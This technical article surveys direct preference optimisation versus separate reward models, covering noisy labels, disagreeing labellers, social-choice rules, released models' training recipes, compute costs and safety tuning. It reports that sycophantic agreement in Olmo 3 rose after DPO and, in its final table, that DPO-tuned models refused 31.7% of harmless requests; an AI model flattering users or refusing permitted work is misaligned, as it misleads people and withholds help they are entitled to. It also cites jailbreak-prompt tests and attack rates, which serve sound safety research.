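In the team's controlled experiments, a seven-billion-parameter reward model, instead of people, labelled prompts and responses from Anthropic's dialogue data according to the Bradley-Terry model and later judged the trained policies. The table shows Pythia-2.8B's average win rate against the supervised model's responses and the dataset's preferred responses. The last two columns show results after the team reversed 30% or 45% of the preferences.

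| Method | Training time (hours) | No added noise | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.92 | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 1.55 | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 2.67 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

Without added noise, DP3O trained on the same responses as DPO and closed half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. A separate preference model therefore helps even without fresh responses. Iterative DPO still scored 4.7 points higher than DP3O, though Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable. The difference could come from fresh responses or from choosing the best and worst of several responses for each prompt.

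The policy also did worse when the team took the probabilities from an implicit reward instead of an explicit preference model. They suggest that implicit rewards are too flexible. When both started from the same network, the implicit reward could memorise randomly reversed labels, while the explicit model did no better than guessing. This weakness differs from the misspecification that AuxDPO addresses, where a policy has too little freedom to express the true reward.

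The improvement was smaller with real models. After training on UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 17.6% with DP3O and 15.1% with DPO. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 19.3% and 18.2%. For both models, the two methods tied on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

### Where direct methods hold their own

In the experiments with noisy labels, a separate preference model hurt only when the labels were very poor. Iterative DPO still beat ordinary DPO with 30% of the preferences reversed. With 45% reversed, it trained on its preference model's mistakes in every round and ended far below ordinary DPO. DP3O beat both at each noise level because its targets preserved the preference model's uncertainty instead of reducing each estimate to a definite winner.

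*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) improves a direct method without adding a reward model. Its method, PEPO, divides the dataset into parts, trains a separate policy on each with a modified DPO loss, and favours responses to which all the policies give a high probability. In simplified form, without a correction for each policy's scale, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any policy gives each response and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two policies give response A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and both give B 0.3, the lowest values are 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. B is then three times as likely as A, although the average of the two policies would favour A.

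This caution protects against choosing a response that looks good only because of a few unrepresentative comparisons. For finite sets of prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO can perform comparably to any policy whose typical responses the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover the responses of every policy under consideration. Barla and colleagues also report consistent improvements over DPO on three models of seven or eight billion parameters, and good results on a 34-billion-parameter model. However, their proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and generating text with PEPO requires running several policies.

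Implicit rewards can also improve with a different training objective. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) trains an implicit reward to estimate the value of a partly written response. This reward was competitive with a strong explicit reward model at choosing the best of several complete answers. Older implicit rewards, including DPO's, also did reasonably well at this, but unlike the new one, they fell behind at finding the step where an answer goes wrong.

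## One policy for people who disagree

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement between labellers as noise around a shared score. When people want different things, whoever chooses the loss therefore decides how much each person's preferences count, whether or not the method trains a separate reward model.

### A majority that cares less

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B by a utility gap of 2, and the other 40% prefer B by a gap of 4. Each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, using their own utilities.

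| Group | Share | Utility of A minus utility of B | How often A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 2 | 88% |
| Minority | 40% | −4 | 2% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.4 on average | 54% |

If the dataset doesn't record who gave which answer, it shows only that 54% of the answers favour A. A Bradley-Terry fit then scores A 0.14 higher than B, although B's average utility is 0.4 higher. More labels would only measure the 54% more precisely. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, DPO trains a policy that produces A 81% of the time. The policy that maximises average utility minus the same KL penalty would produce A 2% of the time.

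The reversal happens because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. A gap of 4 instead of 2 raises a group's vote for its favourite only from 88% to 98%. Even if the minority preferred B by 40, A would still win 53% of the pooled votes. The same 54% would result if everybody preferred A by 0.14, in which case A would be the right choice.

A separately trained reward model has the same error, because it minimises the same loss on the same votes. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy towards A because of A's false lead of 0.14. Nash learning also favours A, because A wins more than half the time.

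### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as any information that affects a judgement but is not an input to the model, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions the labeller followed. The paper proves that when context is hidden, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives each candidate points according to its place in every voter's ranking.

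The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score. It also includes a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite. Leaving that penalty aside, the best fit for $m$ responses makes each one's predicted share of wins equal its actual share:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y'}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y'}p(y\succ y').$$

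The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side is an increasing function of $r(y)$, the same function for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. This argument holds regardless of why people voted as they did.

If scores must be linear in a fixed set of features, a Bradley-Terry fit can rank one response above another even when every voter prefers the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this result, which is by Ge and colleagues.

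Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count gives the same order as average utility when people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for each response. The gap in utility between two responses then varies symmetrically around its average. In the 60–40 example, the majority's gap is 2.4 above the average and the minority's is 3.6 below it, so the condition fails. The two orders can differ even if, in every pair, most people prefer the response with the higher average utility.

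The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the grant.

They also tested reward models on a real case of hidden context. For half of the comparisons in Anthropic's dialogue data, labellers were asked to choose the more helpful response, and for the other half, the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then used all three to score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, compared with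 25.1% for the model trained on both halves.

### What direct methods do with mixed data

When people differ, one step of DPO's derivation fails. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) takes the average reward across user types as the goal. The policy's log-ratios then represent the average gap, $\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u]$, where $\Delta_u$ is the gap for users of type $u$. But DPO fits $\sigma(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u])$ to votes that occur at a rate of $\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]$. In the 60–40 example, the first quantity is 40% and the second 54%.

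Shirali and colleagues also show that DPO's implicit reward ranks responses by Borda count, including when some responses appear in the data more often than others. Each response's count is then its win rate against the responses that happened to be sampled. IPO maximises this win rate by design, so replacing the logistic loss does not help. How developers sampled the responses can therefore change the result, even with unlimited data and without any cycle in people's preferences. Suppose two equally common types of user have these rewards:

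| Response | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response B beats response A 50.2% of the time. Against response C, B wins 52% of the time and A wins 57%. If C makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the rest are split evenly between A and B, B has the higher win count. If C makes up 4%, A has the higher win count, because it beats C more often than B does.

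Pooling can also favour a response that nobody much likes, as in Dumoulin and colleagues' example of lukewarm coffee. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups judging summaries. One group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but a medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either.

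To see how often sampling affects the ranking, they used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys and estimated how much each political group valued each answer. For 306 questions, some change in how often each answer was sampled would alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it would change the top answer. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. These figures depend on the choice model used to turn survey answers into rewards, and survey options may differ more sharply than two chatbot responses do.

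The team then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, relabelled by three types of simulated user who preferred long, medium or short text. When each comparison came from a random type, a trained reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, while DPO's implicit reward agreed with it on 67.4%. When all three types had to agree on each label, both figures rose by 4.3 points. Mixing labels from different types therefore hurt both methods by about the same amount, and the much larger gap of 22.2 points between them has some other cause.

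A method can drop the reward model, the logistic curve and even comparisons, and still combine the preferences of people who disagree. KTO with equal weights in effect takes a majority vote on each response. Higuchi and Suzuki's method, which imitates the winning responses, gives more weight to whoever supplied more of the votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats direct objectives as rules for picking the winner of a tournament. It also counts the labellers' instructions and the set of responses they see as part of the ballot's design.

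### How much average utility pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the damage using distortion, a term from voting theory. Distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the trained policy achieves, in the worst case over all populations. They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(k\,[u(y_1)-u(y_2)]\big)$. When $k = 5$, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

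Some loss is unavoidable. With $k$ at 5, suppose that about 2.5% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. A then wins half its comparisons with each alternative, and so does every other response. Comparisons from separate, anonymous people cannot reveal which response is A, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other. In general, if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

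$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}.$$

Nash learning achieves this bound exactly. The analysis allows the policy to be any distribution, so DPO and two-stage training have equal distortion. Without a limit on the KL divergence, both select the Borda winner, and their distortion is at most the square of the bound.

| $k$ | Nash learning, the best possible | Proven ceiling for DPO and two-stage training, no KL limit |
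|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large $k$, their true worst case without a KL limit is at least about $k$, twice that of Nash learning.

When the policy must stay close to the reference policy, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the worst case for DPO and two-stage training grows exponentially with $k$. For example, suppose $k$ is 10 and nearly everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while one person in 5,000 values only B, at 1. A and B both lose to C almost every time, but the minority gives B slightly more wins against C than A has. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, DPO therefore gives B a higher implicit reward than A. This would be harmless if the policy could produce C, but if the reference policy almost never does, the KL limit leaves a choice between A and B. DPO then chooses B, whose average utility is 500 times lower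 than A's. Nash learning chooses A, because A beats B 73% of the time.

That example only works if the data is very different from what the reference policy generates. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad DPO can be when the data matches the policy's output. They also find that the distortion can be unlimited if the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently.

Nash learning's guarantee covers the worst case, so Nash learning is not better than other methods on every population. The 60–40 example corresponds to a $k$ of 4, with the majority valuing A at 0.5, the minority valuing B at 1, and each group valuing the other response at 0. The average values are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so any method that picks A has a distortion of 1.33. Without a KL limit, Nash learning also picks A.

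### What it takes to recover the differences

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can always learn the ranking by average reward using only anonymous comparisons, whatever continuous choice model people follow. Any remedy therefore needs more information or a goal other than this ranking.

The smallest addition is a second label from the same person. Such pairs of labels reveal how much the utility gap varies between people, and Shirali and colleagues add this variance to DPO's predicted win rate:

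$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u),$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap. In a small simulation, this moved the policy away from compromise responses and towards those with the highest average reward. But variance does not show which side feels more strongly. In the 60–40 example, the added term lowers the predicted win rate whenever A is ahead, so a policy that starts level would push A's lead beyond 0.14 to explain the same votes.

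A more thorough remedy is to have every type of user label every pair. Shirali and colleagues found a version of the DPO loss that then learns the right policy, but it uses only unanimous votes. A panel of five that matches the 60–40 population has three people from the majority and two from the minority. When the panel is unanimous, it chooses B 88% of the time, which is exactly the rate implied by five times the average gap of −0.4. But the panel is unanimous on only about one vote in 540. Shirali and colleagues also proved that with more than three types of user, every consistent direct loss of this general form must discard the votes on which people disagree. Training a reward model for each type and averaging their scores avoids discarding those votes, but it requires several reward models. DPO can then train on labels derived from the average.

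Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, keep the labellers anonymous and record how long each answer takes. They use a standard model from psychology in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. The choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model, but stronger preferences produce faster answers. In the 60–40 example, the minority would take about 63% as long to answer as the majority. They derive a weight for each response time that makes the average weighted vote equal the average utility gap, even if each person answers only once. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a hasty labeller looks like one with strong preferences. They tested it on simulated data and on choices between sooner and later payments. It would be harder to apply to chatbot responses because people also need time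 to read them, and standard preference datasets do not record response times.

Another approach is to have people choose among three options instead of two, which can distinguish opposing tastes from indifference. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that if half of a population has exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if nobody cared. Suppose half of coffee drinkers prefer iced to lukewarm by 3 units of utility and lukewarm to hot by 3, and the other half have the reverse preferences. Offered all three, 48% choose iced, 48% choose hot and 5% choose lukewarm, whereas indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. With enough variety in the options, one such choice per person identifies the whole distribution of tastes, provided that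 utilities are linear in known features and choices follow the many-option formula based on Luce's axiom.

The EM-DPO training method learns several policies at once, one for each type of labeller. It estimates how likely each labeller is to belong to each type, based on how well that type's policy predicts the labeller's choices. It then retrains every policy with DPO, weighting each labeller's comparisons by those probabilities, and repeats. The data must identify which choices came from the same labeller, and training compute and storage grow with the number of types. If developers can deploy only one policy, a second algorithm searches for the one that minimises the largest loss to any type.

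Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, describe a method that needs no labels for people or groups. It starts with a pool of random policies or reward functions, shuffles the recorded preferences and goes through them in order. At each preference, it keeps only the candidates that agree with it, unless none do. Repeating this with new shuffles selects a varied set of candidates, and the algorithm adds random noise to them and starts again. If people never make mistakes, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative satisfies all the same preferences and more. Real recorded preferences don't meet that condition, and in the 60–40 example 12% of the majority's own votes go to B. Somebody must also choose which of the final policies each user gets.

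Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a less demanding change: training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response. Scoring responses by the bottom 1% of the range roughly halved the combined model's preference for harmful responses, from 25.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. However, a separate range for each response does not show whether the people who dislike one response also dislike another. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues argue that fairness over a long task depends on this overlap.

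Developers who know something about each user can give different people different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes a user's group memberships as input. In every group, including overlapping ones, it eventually matches the bound that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. The data required grows slowly with the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. They tested the method on ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, simulating one comparison per person. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning, which trains on everyone's pooled votes, did worse than random choice for that group. The method chooses among a fixed list of responses,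 and nobody has yet used it to train a language model.

The information these methods need is often missing. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that two newer datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, include details about their labellers, whereas Anthropic's dialogue data came from about 115 people and doesn't record who labelled what. Disagreement also isn't always a sign of different types of people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that it can arise because people had to pick a winner when they would rather have given another answer.

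### Which rule is the right one

Even knowing everyone's utilities completely would not settle what a single policy should do. The 60–40 example illustrates this if we give each group a utility of 0 for the response it likes less and ignore the KL penalty.

| Goal | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Win the most votes (Borda count, Nash learning) | 1 |
| Maximise the utility of the worse-off group | 0.67 |
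| Give each response the same share as its supporters | 0.60 |
| Minimise the largest loss compared with a group's favourite | 0.33 |
| Maximise average utility | 0 |

Shirali and colleagues prefer the average, partly because they can prove that the data determine an answer only when the goal is a weighted sum of people's rewards. The data do not determine one when the goal is to help the worse-off group, as in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). For example, adding 2 to the minority's utility for both responses would not change any votes, but it would raise the best probability of A under this goal from 0.67 to 1.

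The average also has a weakness, because it requires utilities to be comparable between people. In the Bradley-Terry model, a utility gap of 4 rather than 2 means only that a person chooses more consistently. If the minority are simply more careful labellers, B's advantage disappears. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that although the Borda count gave too little weight to the students who needed grants, giving full weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

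Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, argue that a policy should give each response a probability proportional to the number of people who like it best. Without a KL penalty, RLHF and NLHF give all the probability to whichever of two responses has 50.1% support, so a tiny shift in opinion can move all of it to the other. A proportional policy avoids such jumps and limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, which labellers have an incentive to do under the Borda count. Pairwise data can't determine exactly how many people like each response best, but they set upper limits. If people answer without noise, the share who like a response best can't exceed its share of the vote in the pairwise comparison where it does worst. Kim and colleagues use these limits to build an approximately proportional policy.

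Reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example in which 23 voters rank three options. The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, picks A. Ranked pairs, which resolves a cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority, picks B. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet three conditions without making one person a dictator. The rule must always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order each pair using only people's preferences between those two. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should deliberately choose the rule, the people they ask, and the questions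 they ask them.

Some theorists defend RLHF, the standard method. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison. But if a pair has only one vote, that vote is the recorded majority even if most of the wider population would disagree with it.

The dispute matters much less if people don't have to share a policy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation, which in the 60–40 example could give everyone the response they prefer. Shirali and colleagues think a shared policy may still be better where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. They consider the choice of rule a question of social policy, and accept that a policymaker might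 reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight than the average gives them.

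## What the assumptions change in practice

A formula for how people choose can be wrong about people only if the data contains their choices, and for many models released since 2025 it does not. Developers still use DPO's loss, but they often apply it to pairs ranked by another model, and several have reintroduced a separate reward model alongside it.

### Where released models use DPO

Four technical reports describe a DPO stage in detail: *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025), *Ministral 3* (Mistral, 2026), *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) and *Limite 1B* (2026). In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert adds SmolLM 3, LFM2 and Nemotron 3. In the table, "RL" means online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a program or another model scores them.

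| Model | Date | Form of DPO | Place in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | DPO on reasoning traces | After supervised training, with no RL |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | Length-normalised, on partly fresh responses | Before a final RL stage |
| Olmo 3 Think | November 2025 | Fixed dataset | Between supervised training and RL |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | Combined with BCO, fixed dataset | A single offline stage |
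| Ministral 3 Instruct | January 2026 | Online | Last, after supervised training |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | January 2026 | Online | Last, after RL |
| Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium | May 2026 | Online | An additional alignment stage |
| Limite 1B | November 2026 | Length-normalised, fixed dataset | After distillation from a larger model, before RL |

OpenAI also lets customers run DPO on its models. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used this service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini on 438 pairs.

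The online versions rely on a separately trained judge, so they are not direct methods in the strict sense. Mistral's team sampled two responses to each prompt from the current policy and had a pairwise reward model estimate the probability that each would win. The policy then trained on these probabilities instead of on a definite winner. If the judge gives one response a 55% chance, the loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap of 0.2, and at 95% the best gap is 2.9. The team also adjusted the judge's temperature to calibrate its probabilities, which sets how far the policy moves. Halving the log-odds, for example, would turn 95% into 81%. The logistic formula therefore matters more here than in ordinary DPO with one label per pair.

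The Olmo 3 Think team built preference pairs without anyone choosing between the responses. They took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training Olmo further to imitate the larger model's answers made it worse, but training it on the contrast between the two models' answers made it better. Because the larger model's response is always preferred, the labels are unanimous and DPO's loss has no finite minimum. The team found that stopping early was important. The logistic curve is used here as a classification loss, which requires no assumption about human choice.

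Such pairs can still carry a preference nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users for the sake of agreeing) in the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through RL. Training only on pairs from a strong and a weak model raised the rate more than training only on pairs GPT-4.1 had judged.

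Online RL now does much of what DPO did in 2023 and 2024. The Olmo team note that most of the recent recipes for open reasoning models left out preference tuning, and their own RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RL. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineering resources for methods that can produce better models. His opinion is informed, but these companies publish little about their training. The two methods can also complement each other. In the Olmo team's experiments, RL helped more after DPO than directly after supervised training.

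### Memory, compute and data

A seven-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes to store at two bytes per parameter. DPO needs two copies, the policy and the reference policy, or only one if developers compute the reference probabilities in advance. Two-stage training with PPO adds a reward model and a value network, which estimates future reward. If all four networks are the same size, they take about 56 gigabytes. Both methods need additional memory for the gradients and optimiser data of the networks being trained.

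This advantage has shrunk because newer RL methods need fewer networks. Olmo's version compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, which replaces the value network. It also drops the KL penalty, so it needs no reference policy. For mathematics and code, a program scores the responses.

The larger saving now comes from not generating responses during training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a sweep of learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per job. The first RL runs took about five days, and the team later continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. One DPO job used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours, and the RL extension used about 113,000. At the team's price of $2 per GPU-hour, the DPO job cost at most about $2,300 and the RL extension about $226,000. Generating responses accounted for most of the RL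 cost. Twenty machines generated text for every eight that trained the model, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting.

| Benchmark | Supervised | After DPO | After RL | After extended RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
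| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO produced a good part of the gains in mathematics and programming with a small part of the resources. It did not improve how well the model followed exact instructions, a task where RL had a program to check the answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the only test here that measures a judge's preference, extended RL erased all of DPO's gain.

Data needs vary more with the goal than with the method. The Olmo team used 200,000 pairs for DPO and about 105,000 prompts for RL. Each pair requires two finished responses, but developers can reuse it in every later run, whereas RL generates new responses each time. Small projects can use much less data. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) tuned models of 7 to 12 billion parameters for safety on about 27,000 pairs. They did this on a single 96-gigabyte GPU by compressing the weights and training only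 a small set of added parameters.

### What oversight loses without a reward model

Developers can test a reward model before any policy has learned from it, for example by checking whether it scores long or flattering answers too highly. If they find a fault, they can correct the reward model and repeat only the policy training. They can also use it to filter data or rank another model's output. DPO trains a single network that both scores answers and generates them, so someone who finds a fault has to change the data and train the policy again. Developers can still inspect the comparisons, but reading 200,000 of them does not show what a network will learn from them.

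Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an economic argument for keeping preferences out of a predictor's training. Suppose a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor with calibrated probabilities should treat whenever the probability of illness is at least 20%. If the two errors become equally bad, the threshold moves to 50% and the predictor needs no retraining. A predictor trained with the original weighting built in may no longer distinguish a 25% risk from a 40% risk, because both led to treatment, and no later adjustment can recover the difference. Gans proves that preference-free training is at least as good for every decision, provided that building in preferences makes extra information less valuable during training. This condition fails for some common ways of weighting errors. The advantage can also reverse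 when people find it hard to apply the right threshold.

Gans extends the argument to RLHF, where training on one fixed weighting of goals makes a model less useful when the goals change. This applies equally to two-stage and DPO policies. A reward model restores flexibility only if its owners keep and reuse it.

An implicit reward can serve some of these uses. Anyone with the policy and its reference policy can compute it, and the Olmo team have published the checkpoints from each stage. It has to be computed from the DPO checkpoint, because the final model's log-ratio also includes the effect of RL. It can identify the training pairs that the policy still gets wrong. It can also rank answers from other models, though trained reward models usually performed better on new wording in the experiments on chat data.

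It is a poor judge of the policy it comes from. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

which is never negative and grows as the policy drifts. A policy that has collapsed into repeating one bad phrase would earn a high average. An auditor who wants to know whether training went wrong needs a judge that did not change along with the policy.

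### Forced choices, ties and missing answers

Data collection can build in an assumption before anyone picks a loss. Suppose 100 people compare A and B: 40 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 50 see no difference. If the developers discard the ties, A wins 80% of the remaining votes and DPO sets the reward gap to 1.39. If they count each tie as half a win, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues did, A wins 65% and the gap is 0.62. Forcing the other 50 to choose would also give about 65% if they chose at random, but the developers could no longer tell them apart from people with firm and opposing views.

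A forced choice between two bad answers causes a different problem, because one of them has to be preferred. Safety datasets can avoid this by asking about each response separately. SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that Cherednichenko and Klypa describe, uses such labels to discard pairs in which both responses are unsafe and to reverse the preference when only the preferred response is unsafe. The resulting data deliberately departs from what people chose. Other interventions are simpler. *Ministral 3* describes a rule that any response stuck in an endless loop loses automatically, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* presents every question with its answers in both orders, so that position cannot predict the winner. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that rewording the question can change the answers too.

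### Which pairs people compare

When people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the outcome can depend on which pairs are compared, as it did in the earlier preference cycle. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for IPO, whose optimal policy depends on each response's win rate against the sampled opponents.

Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, the response that beats each of the others head to head. But against an even mixture of the three, B wins 63% of the time and A only 53%, so IPO favours B. If C makes up just 10% of the mixture and A and B share the rest equally, A comes out slightly ahead. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution puts the Condorcet winner first for every possible set of preferences. For any particular set that has a Condorcet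 winner, some distribution puts it first, but finding that distribution requires an estimate of the preferences the data were collected to measure.

The difficulty disappears when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of the two margins. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both guarantee this. IPO then ranks responses correctly under any sampling, although how strongly it favours the top response still depends on which responses are sampled for comparison.

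### When outputs become the next training data

Many developers repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses and training again. Chen and colleagues model this with two settings. The first, $\lambda$, is the share of sampled responses that come from the current policy instead of a fixed source. The second, $\alpha$, measures how closely the reference policy follows the current one, from 0 (fixed) to 1 (replaced every round).

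Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, $\tau$ is 0.1, and the reference policy initially gives both responses equal probability. One round of IPO raises A's log-odds by 1, to a probability of 73%. If the reference policy is fixed, later rounds keep it at 73%. If each round's policy becomes the next reference policy, the log-odds rise by 1 every round, and A's probability goes from 73% to 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3%. The response that 40% of people prefer then almost never appears, although nobody's preferences have changed. Chen and colleagues prove that replacing the reference policy every round always causes this collapse when preferences satisfy a strict form of strong transitivity. Keeping the reference policy partly fixed prevents total collapse, but the policy can still come very close to it.

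Cycles produce a different failure. In a cycle where each response beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+a$, and with an even reference policy and fixed source, the process never settles if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2}>1.$$

For the earlier 70–30 cycle, $a$ is 0.2. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the reference policy is fixed and every response is drawn from the current policy, the left side is 1.33. If the initial policy produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the most common responses in the next five rounds are C, B, B, A and C, with shares between 48% and 64%. The equilibrium is an even mixture, but complete retraining in each round overshoots it. Drawing half the responses from the fixed source lowers the left side to 0.33, and the policy settles at one third for each response.

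The team found both patterns in simulations with preferences based on NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, and their analysis of DPO gives similar results. HelpSteer contains ratings of single responses rather than choices between them, so for each pair the team picked one rated quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a probability with the logistic curve. This gave 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, but that ratio is weak evidence of how often people's choices are cyclic, because switching qualities from pair to pair can itself create cycles. The simulations also updated four probabilities per prompt instead of a language model. They support mixing in older data and keeping a fixed reference policy, but they don't show that online DPO as Mistral practises it, with many small updates, would oscillate.

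### Safety tuning with direct methods

Cherednichenko and Klypa compared DPO, IPO, SafeDPO and their own method, Suan, on eight base models that had first been trained to follow instructions. For DPO and IPO, every training pair consisted of one safe and one unsafe response. The table averages the results over the eight models. The attack rate is the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that got an unsafe answer, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests in OR-Bench that the model refused. An AI judge scored helpfulness from 1 to 5. MMLU tests general knowledge.

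| Training | Attack rate (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Helpfulness | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 39.6 | 1.9 | 4.31 | 59.0 |
| DPO | 4.8 | 31.7 | 3.93 | 54.6 |
| IPO | 26.3 | 4.0 | 4.30 | 58.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1 | 20.6 | 3.15 | 49.9 |
| Suan | 11.6 | 4.0 | 4.37 | 57.7 |

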